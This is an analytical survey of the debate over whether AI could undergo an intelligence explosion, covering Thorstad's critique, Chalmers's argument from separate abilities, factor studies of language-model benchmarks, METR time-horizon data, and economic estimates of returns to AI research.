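Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough for an explosion, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

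Thorstad also says that Bostrom misreads the history of computing. Bostrom's model assumes that roughly constant effort produced the steady doubling, but effort rose eighteen-fold, and Thorstad concludes that improvement was getting harder.

Each doubling of chip capacity has taken more research effort over time, but Bostrom's equation counts the effort needed for each additional unit of capability, which fell sharply. In 2014, a year's research added about three million times as much capacity as in 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit had fallen by a factor of more than 150,000. This is a smaller fall than Bostrom's model requires, but it would still produce hyperbolic growth if machines did the research and their contribution grew in proportion to their capacity.

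Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than chip capacity. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, as with Elo points, each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort by the end.

### The debate since the paper

Thorstad had not changed his mind by October 2025, when he recorded *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety. He still thought it a mistake to dismiss the singularity because nobody can define intelligence. One could combine a hundred IQ tests, exams and AI benchmarks, and ask whether machines' scores will improve at an accelerating rate until they far exceed people's. He accepted that other researchers, including Epoch AI, had built models that support explosive growth, but said that critics of his paper seldom responded with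 such a model.

More often, Thorstad said, people told him that they had never made such a strong claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and has much better arguments behind it. They also defend the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad described weak versions as the claim that AI will improve until it reaches roughly human ability, without accelerating or producing machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called this backpedalling, and said it was an entirely different claim that needed its own discussion.

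Thorstad is right that arguments for a bold claim can't be used to support a modest one, or the other way round. But he has not drawn the line between them consistently. In the paper, he allows that the hypothesis might involve "prolonged exponential" growth. On the forum in 2024, he insisted that exponential growth is not accelerating growth, because its percentage rate is constant. By that stricter standard, a series of machines, each ten per cent more intelligent than the last and produced at equal intervals, would not be a singularity even if it ended far above human intelligence.

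El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. He also argued that returns were falling, because yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU is a poor measure of returns, because scores can't go above 100 per cent and gains must shrink as systems approach that limit. One would also expect costs to rise while people still do most of the research, whether or not progress accelerates once machines take over.

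Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They write that obstacles in finite systems usually turn such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. But the automation of AI research has just begun, and nobody knows at what point those obstacles will take effect.

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis improbable in his paper but gives no probability. In his forum comments, he explains that he leaves personal probabilities out of his academic papers when his arguments don't give adequate grounds for them. In the Into AI Safety interview, he said that he was hesitant about his own ability to forecast AI, and that sceptics had made ungrounded forecasts too, with some announcing that AI would never do something that it did six months later.

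## Whether an intelligence explosion needs a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that without a linear ordering, meaning a single scale that ranks all minds, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". They are right, but another quantity, such as the ability to write software, could grow exponentially instead, and that might change the world just as much. They don't deny this, and write only that predictions of an intelligence explosion "sometimes rely" on a linear ordering.

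Chalmers had already developed a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He offered it to readers who think there are many ways to evaluate a mind, none of which deserves to be called intelligence.

### Two abilities in place of one

Intelligence plays two roles in the original argument, and Chalmers replaces it with a separate ability for each, G and H. G is self-amplifying, so an increase in it brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming. We can probably build systems that program better than we do, and those systems should be able to write still better ones. H is an ability we care about, such as doing science or making peace. Many of these abilities don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they increase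 along with one that does.

Chalmers also defines G′, the power to build systems with G. If the best programming system that a team could build has a skill of 1.2, the team's G′ is 1.2, whatever its own skill. Two further definitions describe how one ability follows another:

- G *strictly tracks* H if more G always brings at least proportionately more H. Whenever system a has more G than system b, H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).
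- G *loosely tracks* H if H passes any level one cares to name once G is high enough.

If one system has three times as much G as another, strict tracking requires it to have at least three times as much H. Loose tracking allows H to lag far behind G, as long as H has no upper limit.

The argument then needs two premises:

1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us. We can build a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems that follow.
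2. G loosely tracks H in those systems.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H far exceed human levels.

To prove it, let r be the first machine's G divided by ours, which is more than 1 by the first premise. Since the first machine has r times our G, it has at least r times our G′ by strict tracking. The best system we could build was the first machine itself, so the first machine can build one with at least r times its own G. That second machine has at least r² times our G, the third has at least r³ times, and the nth has at least rⁿ times. Because r is more than 1, G eventually passes every level, and by the second premise, so does H.

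Like the original argument, the proof contains no dates, so to get an explosion one has to add that the generations are short.

Toby Walsh objects that the idea of a singularity "confuses intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve" that intelligence (quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to him). Chalmers's reconstruction distinguishes these two abilities, as G and G′, but its first premise assumes that they rise together. Someone who thinks that excellent programmers might be no better than mediocre ones at building programming systems should reject that premise.

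### Programming, mathematics and persuasion

Suppose that a research team scores 1 in each of programming, mathematics and persuasion. It builds a machine that scores 1.2 in programming, and each machine then builds a successor whose programming score is 20 per cent higher than its own. If G is the programming score, G′ is always 1.2 times G, so G strictly tracks G′. Suppose also that a machine's mathematics score is the square root of G and its persuasion score is 2 − 1/G.

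| Generation | Programming (G) | Mathematics (√G) | Persuasion (2 − 1/G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the team) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 2.49 | 1.84 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 6.19 | 1.97 |
| 26 | 114 | 10.7 | 1.99 |
| 51 | 10,920 | 104 | 1.9999 |

Programming passes a hundred times the team's level in generation 26, and mathematics does so in generation 51. Persuasion never reaches twice the team's level. G tracks mathematics loosely but not strictly, because quadrupling programming skill only doubles mathematical skill. It doesn't track persuasion even loosely. Yet persuasion is slightly ahead of mathematics after five generations, so nobody could tell from early test scores alone which of the two would explode.

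Chalmers's informal definition of loose tracking requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. Persuasion meets this definition because it rises in every generation, but it doesn't meet the formal definition, which the proof needs.

None of this ranks anyone by overall intelligence. Suppose a gifted politician scores 2.5 for persuasion and 1 for the other two abilities. She is more persuasive than every machine in the series, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel could deny that there is any fact about whether she or the generation 51 machine is more intelligent. The machine's programming score would still be almost eleven thousand times hers.

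The premises can be weaker than this. One suitable type of system and a limited number of generations are enough, as in Chalmers's original argument. Two abilities could also amplify each other when neither would be enough alone, for example if better programming systems depended on advances in both mathematics and programming. G need not track H itself, as long as it tracks H′, the power to build systems with H. In Chalmers's example, a brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a machine whose own persuasion stops short of 2 might build a separate system that persuades far better, if it chose to.

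The reconstruction also gives the human level no special role. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Walsh complains that believers in the singularity often treat human intelligence as a critical threshold. With G and H, the threshold is the point where a system can build something with more G than it has itself. Chalmers notes that a system far below us overall might in principle reach that point, though it isn't obvious that any such system is possible.

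### Each ability still needs a measure

Even without a scale for whole minds, the argument needs a way to measure particular abilities. Chalmers counts a score as measuring an ability if it puts systems in the right order. He adds in brackets that one might also want the size of the scores to correspond to degrees of the ability. The argument needs this second condition too. Suppose that no possible system could reach 2 for persuasion, and that somebody replaces every persuasion score P with 1/(2 − P), much as Hutter rescaled chess scores. The order of the systems stays the same, but for the machines in the example the new score equals G. Their persuasion scores now pass every level, although no machine has become more persuasive.

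This trick would fail if the politician existed. Any score that keeps the order must put every machine below her finite score, so the machines can't pass it whatever numbers we choose.

The first premise is more sensitive to the choice of scale than the second. Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without limit on either implies growth without limit on the other, as with an ability and its logarithm. Loose tracking therefore still holds after a switch to a similar measure of H. Strict tracking may fail, as may the proportionality thesis, because steady 20 per cent gains shrink on a logarithmic scale and programming is no longer self-amplifying. The argument needs a measure on which "20 per cent better at programming" means something, and such a measure is easier to find for one ability than for an entire mind. One example is the number of standard jobs a system can finish with a given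 amount of computing power.

### A scale without an explosion

A single scale with no upper limit doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose all minds lie on one endless line and distances along it are meaningful. The best human scores 100, and so does the first AI system able to improve AI. Every two years, the latest system builds a successor that scores 10 points more. The machines reach 200 after 20 years, 400 after another 40 and 800 after another 80. They eventually pass every level, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis excludes linear growth like this, which doesn't accelerate in either absolute or percentage terms.

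A different scale could make these steady gains look exponential, an objection one could draw from Walsh's point about logarithmic scales in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). But switching to a scale that preserves only the order of the original means giving up half of the single-scale claim, namely that distances on the scale are meaningful.

An explosion can also happen on a scale that has a top. Let people score 1 and the best possible mind 1,000, and suppose that the gain in each generation shrinks as the machines approach the maximum:

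Gain = 20% × (1 − score/1,000)

The machines score about 105 in generation 26, compared with 114 without a ceiling. The ceiling makes a large difference only later. By generation 40 the machines score about 636, compared with 1,470 without it. Where people are on the scale matters more than whether the scale has a top. If people scored 250, no machine could exceed four times their level.

Hutter defines an intelligence explosion as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and an intelligence singularity as infinite intelligence in finite time. Only the second requires a scale without a top. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence that ends with AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. They also say that recursive self-improvement could in principle make AI progress faster than exponential. To count as superintelligent in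 their account, a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. That bar is well below AIXI, so AI could pass it very quickly and still be far from the maximum.

### Four combinations

The examples show that each claim can be true when the other is false. People in the debate have taken positions covering all four combinations.

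| | Expects or argues for an explosion | Doubts that there will be one |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a single scale | Hutter, whose scale has a maximum; Yudkowsky | Thorstad, who grants general intelligence only for the sake of argument |
| Does without a single scale | Chalmers, in the argument from G and H, which gives up the scale only for the sake of argument | Kelly, who expects many different kinds of mind |

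Chalmers lists Hutter as one of four commentators on his paper who wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. Hutter also helped devise a measure of intelligence that has a maximum, so he is a clear example of someone who expects an explosion without needing an unlimited scale.

Thorstad has some sympathy with doubts about general intelligence. He sets them aside because they are controversial, and he thinks the falsity of the singularity hypothesis shouldn't be. He adds in a footnote, citing Chalmers, that defenders of the hypothesis may not need the concept of general intelligence. Targeting sustained growth was sensible because his case against it applies to both versions of the argument, whereas refuting only the single scale would leave the argument from G and H unanswered. McDermott allows that machines may surpass every human but doubts the explosion, and he uses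 the scale without treating it as a concession.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) replaces a single number for research progress with two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Neither measures general intelligence, and capability can't exceed 100 per cent. In this model, gains in capability alone don't produce an explosion, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks. For example, a thousand chips divided equally among 50 research tasks provide 20 chips per task, but only 10 per task if there are 100 tasks.

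The psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen belong near Kelly in the table. Thorstad lists them among those who question the concept of general intelligence, and Chalmers lists them among the wholehearted sceptics about a singularity. Heylighen thinks accounts of AI neglect the body, and Nunn thinks they neglect culture. Chalmers answers that developers could build both in. Some critics say that real intelligence is understanding, and he replies that the argument works just as well with "understanding" in place of "intelligence". The logic is unaffected, but every such substitution needs a new defence of the first premise, which here is that a system with more understanding is proportionately better at building systems that understand.

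Chilson and Schwitzgebel belong in the lower row but not clearly in either column. They expect strange intelligence rather than a superintelligence that beats us at almost everything, but they don't argue that any particular ability will grow slowly.

### Which abilities follow?

The argument from G and H relies on an empirical assumption about which abilities rise with G, rather than an assumption about the structure of minds. If one underlying ability drove performance at every task, raising it would improve performance at all of them. Without such an ability, someone who expects superintelligence has to defend the second premise separately for research, strategy, persuasion and nearly everything else that people do.

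Machines might become ever better programmers without getting better at solving social problems or waging war. Chalmers calls this kind of failure a correlation obstacle. He leaves open how strongly such abilities are correlated, but suspects that enough of them would improve together to make an explosion interesting. His main reason is that skill at design probably correlates better with H′, the ability to create systems that have H, than with H itself, since a good designer can build a system to do what the designer can't.

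That help has limits, because a designer improving a system that gives speeches needs some way to tell good speeches from bad ones, and being an excellent programmer may not provide one. Ord describes a similar difficulty in current AI. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. He concludes that even unlimited computing power and efficiency need not produce a system more capable than people in every area. A narrow measure of ability could therefore rise without limit while a measure that covers more kinds of task did not.

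*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, raises a doubt about the first premise. It warns that AI getting better at improving AI over a few generations doesn't necessarily imply sustained acceleration. It also leaves the second premise in doubt, since it still lists whether advances in AI research will lead to broader growth in capability as a question for future work.

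Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, we would still have to find out what a high-scoring machine could do. Chalmers says that an intelligence explosion would interest us only if intelligence correlated with particular abilities, and that, depending on how we measure it, intelligence might correlate much more strongly with calculation than with wisdom.

How many abilities must increase with G depends on what one is trying to show. Superintelligence in the usual sense requires nearly all of them to do so. A few might be enough for machines to transform science or give one country a decisive military advantage.

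## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

If AI systems become much better at AI research, their other abilities might rise too, or might fall far behind. Chalmers could only guess which in 2010, when there were hardly any general-purpose AI systems to study. There are now thousands of language models, and developers run many of the same tests on them. Researchers can therefore check whether models that do well on one test also do well on the others, as Spearman did with schoolchildren.

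### What the factor studies found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 distinct models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. They selected these from 3,862 models in a public repository, many of which were near-copies of one another. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests taken by people. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the models' scores.

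However, the tests were rather similar. Nine of the twelve came from one collection, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether the models show intelligence or only achievement, like that of a pupil who does well in every exam after studying for all of them.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three components captured about 97 per cent of the variance in the test scores of the models they studied. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

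Newer studies also find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that it explains 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 popular benchmarks. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the first factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, and that there are statistical grounds for keeping up to two more factors.

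Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Like Hutter's rescaled chess scores, the index has no maximum, although no model can score above 100 per cent on any of its benchmarks.

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A language model that beats another at mathematics will therefore probably beat it at coding too. This counts somewhat against Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that excellent performance on one type of task can't justify assumptions about abilities beyond it. But the correlations only compare models with each other, so we can't infer from them how a model that beats people at mathematics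 will compare with people at something else.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in models' benchmark scores. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Models score high on the second, much weaker component if they are good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

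Two other studies question what the general factor means. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) follows it over time, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compares it with model size.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance described by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
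| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, newest models only | 4 | 4 | 64% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. Even if the scores were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 25 per cent of the variance with four tests and at least about 5 per cent with 19.

Krakauer finds that the general factor has weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In that group, the average correlation between tests fell to 0.43, slightly below the usual figure for people. Krakauer says that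 four models are far too few to establish a trend. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models, which could weaken the correlations without any change in the models' abilities.

Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the five tests count almost equally in that factor, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are better evidence of specialisation. Models that do better than the general factor predicts on competition mathematics tend to do so on graduate-level science too, and the same is true of school arithmetic and programming.

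### Why scores can rise together without one underlying ability

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one separately because customers want models that can do many things.

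Suppose a company releases three models in a row, each better than the last at AI research, medicine and negotiation. It then trains a fourth to be better at AI research, without trying to improve the other two abilities.

| Model | AI research | Medicine | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Third | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Fourth, in the deep world | 80 | 90 | 85 |
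| Fourth, in the contingent world | 80 | 70 | 65 |

The scores of the first three models are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the variance. Nobody could tell from those scores which world the company is in. To assess the case for an intelligence explosion, we need to know what happens to the fourth model, because the feedback loop directly improves only the ability to build AI.

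Larger models with more training data tend to do better at everything, and this could produce a general factor in either world. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, which accounts for just under half of the differences between models on the dominant factor in his data. When Kearns builds size into the statistical model and converts the percentage scores to a different scale, three factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance.

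The split seems to come mainly from the change of scale rather than from including size. Kearns also fitted a version that changes the scale but leaves size out, and it produces nearly the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowers the strength of the largest factor only from 11.70 to 9.34. Size explains some of the general factor, but these results don't show that it explains most of it.

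Release dates could also make scores rise together, because later models are better at most things. Krakauer removed the time trend from each test, so that each model was compared with what one would expect for its release date. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor. This still doesn't establish whether we live in the deep world, because two companies releasing models on the same day may have very different budgets, and the richer one can afford better training in every subject.

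The choice of tests also affects the answer. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one early study of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found only one. It attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models. People design benchmarks for abilities they care about and can mark easily. A collection with more tests of physical skill, tact or long-term planning might produce a weaker general factor.

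Even a real correlation may not hold beyond the range in which researchers observed it. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Growing taller doesn't increase vocabulary, and people keep learning words after they stop growing. Similarly, results on tests that people can write and mark are weak evidence about whether abilities would still rise together in machines far more capable than us.

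"General intelligence" also has two meanings here. For Ilić and Gignac, following the psychologists, it is a pattern of correlations, which could exist even if all the models were weak. According to Krakauer, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence in 2025 as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That definition sets a level across many abilities. A company could reach it by improving each ability separately, so reaching it wouldn't show that one ability lies behind them all.

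### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

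A model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything that takes a person two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so GPT-5's abilities were uneven even within computing.

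METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same idea to nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

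Whether an explosion would be broad depends more on differences in the abilities' growth rates than on differences in their levels. An ability that stays two years behind another will still reach the same levels two years later. But over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only about 2.3-fold. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the gap between two such horizons would still widen without limit if both rates continued.

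Growth rates are also easier to measure than levels, at least for software. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error.

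Doublings of the time horizon don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In some domains, time barely predicts difficulty. METR found only a weak relation between the length of a video and the difficulty of questions about it for models, and didn't calculate a horizon for video.

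METR's earlier set of tasks is now mostly too easy to measure the best models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because so few of the tasks were hard enough to show what the model couldn't do. The trend in these horizons also covers a narrow range of work. METR notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its nine benchmarks mostly leave out.

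### Training on answers that a computer can check

AI systems are easier to train in mathematics and programming than in most other work, because a computer can often check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. A program can easily compare an answer with the correct one, or run a piece of code to see whether it works, as often as developers like. Checking is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

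Ord worries that progress may level off where no such check exists. Whether it does therefore depends on transfer, or how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Benchmarks are a poor guide to transfer. METR says benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, so models will probably do better on them than on real work in the same field. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR grades their work as a whole instead of scoring it by an automatic rule.

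The history of AI includes examples of both strong and weak transfer. Epoch AI contrasts AlphaGo, which was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, with early language models. Training those models to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks. Transfer was more limited in Claude. Anthropic concentrated on getting its models to write software over many steps, and they did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics, even though both subjects have checkable answers. Epoch AI calls this only "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, but notes that developers might spend the money even if transfer were excellent.

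METR has begun to test judgement directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

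These results show that in late 2026 models were still much weaker at some kinds of judgement than at coding. They don't rule out transfer from coding to judgement, because training on code may have improved the models' judgement considerably and still left it below the human level. To measure transfer, researchers would have to train one copy of a model only on tasks that can be checked automatically, leave another copy as it was, and compare the two on work that has no automatic check.

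In fields where no program can recognise a good answer, an AI system could mark the work instead, and its marks could guide training. METR's philosophy task is relevant here because a model that scores arguments less well than people do would give its successors partly wrong feedback. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports that models sometimes make their answers worse when they revise them without outside help, but that reliable identification of the errors can improve the revisions. In programming, the error message from a failed run can supply that information.

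### Signs of a broad or a narrow explosion

A broad explosion would be more likely if models that became better at AI research also improved at work they weren't trained to do. Epoch AI suggests finding unusual benchmarks that played no part in training and checking whether scores on them follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Another sign of broad improvement would be abilities that are far behind coding but growing just as fast, as computer use was in early 2025.

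In a narrow explosion, time horizons for software and AI research would keep doubling while scores for negotiation, strategy or scientific judgement barely moved. Each of these other abilities would improve only after developers had collected data for it. The slow progress of self-driving fits this pattern, although driving also requires skills that most AI research doesn't. The results on judgement come from a single date, so METR would need to repeat the tasks with later models to show whether models are catching up.

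Separate abilities could still improve together if AI systems took over the work of improving each one. Epoch AI writes that in the contingent world every percentage point of improvement "must be paid for", and human developers now do this work. An AI system excellent at AI research could do it instead, by writing the training problems and designing the tests. As Chalmers argued, the system wouldn't need to have the abilities it was improving.

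METR's test-design task matters because an ability with no ready-made check is hard to improve without a useful test. If later models succeed at this task, a broad intelligence explosion will be more plausible, even if abilities still transfer poorly. Some fields would still improve slowly. For example, a system training a model to plan the care of hospital patients would have to wait to find out how the patients did.

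## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

How far an intelligence explosion would spread beyond AI research matters only if AI research can keep speeding up. Thorstad doubts it can, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Economists have framed this disagreement as a question about a few growth rates, which they have tried to estimate in the past two years.

### How quickly ideas arrive

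Most of their models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Jones was writing about whole economies, but Ord explains how others have applied the equation to AI:

Rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for the efficiency of the software, or how much useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power.
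- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.
- λ allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating.
- β allows for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call "fishing out". The higher β is, the faster the pond empties.

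Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as technology improves. If λ and β both equal 1, for example, doubling A halves the rate, and restoring it takes twice as many researchers. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially too.

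### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. If new software lets an AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same chips can run two of them. The amount of research labour is then the computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency, A, and the growth rate becomes:

Growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Better software now speeds up growth by adding researchers, with a strength of λ, and slows it by making the next idea harder to find, with a strength of β. Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the return to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles.

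*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. The table shows what happens next if each new doubling takes three times, twice or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

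| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers triple | Papers double | Papers rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.8 months |
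| Return to research | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

As in the earlier chip example, progress slows down only if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last. If each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last and nothing interrupts the pattern, all later doublings finish within eight months of the start.

A return below 1 could still bring fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this roughly matches how fast the most capable AI systems improve today, when hardware growth also contributes.

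The AI researchers in the toy model become more numerous but not cleverer, so the model describes what Ord calls a labour explosion. Ord regards such models as a lower bound, because an AI system could always put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent, and the fastest route presumably combines greater numbers with greater intelligence. Even if the model predicts that growth will fizzle out, an intelligence explosion might still be possible by another route. Ord thinks no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

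### Estimates of the return

The return to research effort doesn't depend on who does the research, so economists can estimate it from years when people did nearly all of it. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year and growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which gives a return of about 4. Their other estimates come from Epoch AI.

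| Field | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table. Its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the return may be below 1. They then raise the estimates, perhaps doubling them for improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts, and perhaps doubling them again for entirely new abilities. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. The adjustments are informal, and without them the evidence for a return above 1 would be much weaker.

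Eth and Davidson then lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of chips. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Each increase also let them try algorithms that work only at a larger scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. If hardware stops growing when AI takes over all AI research, and nobody intervenes, Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent.

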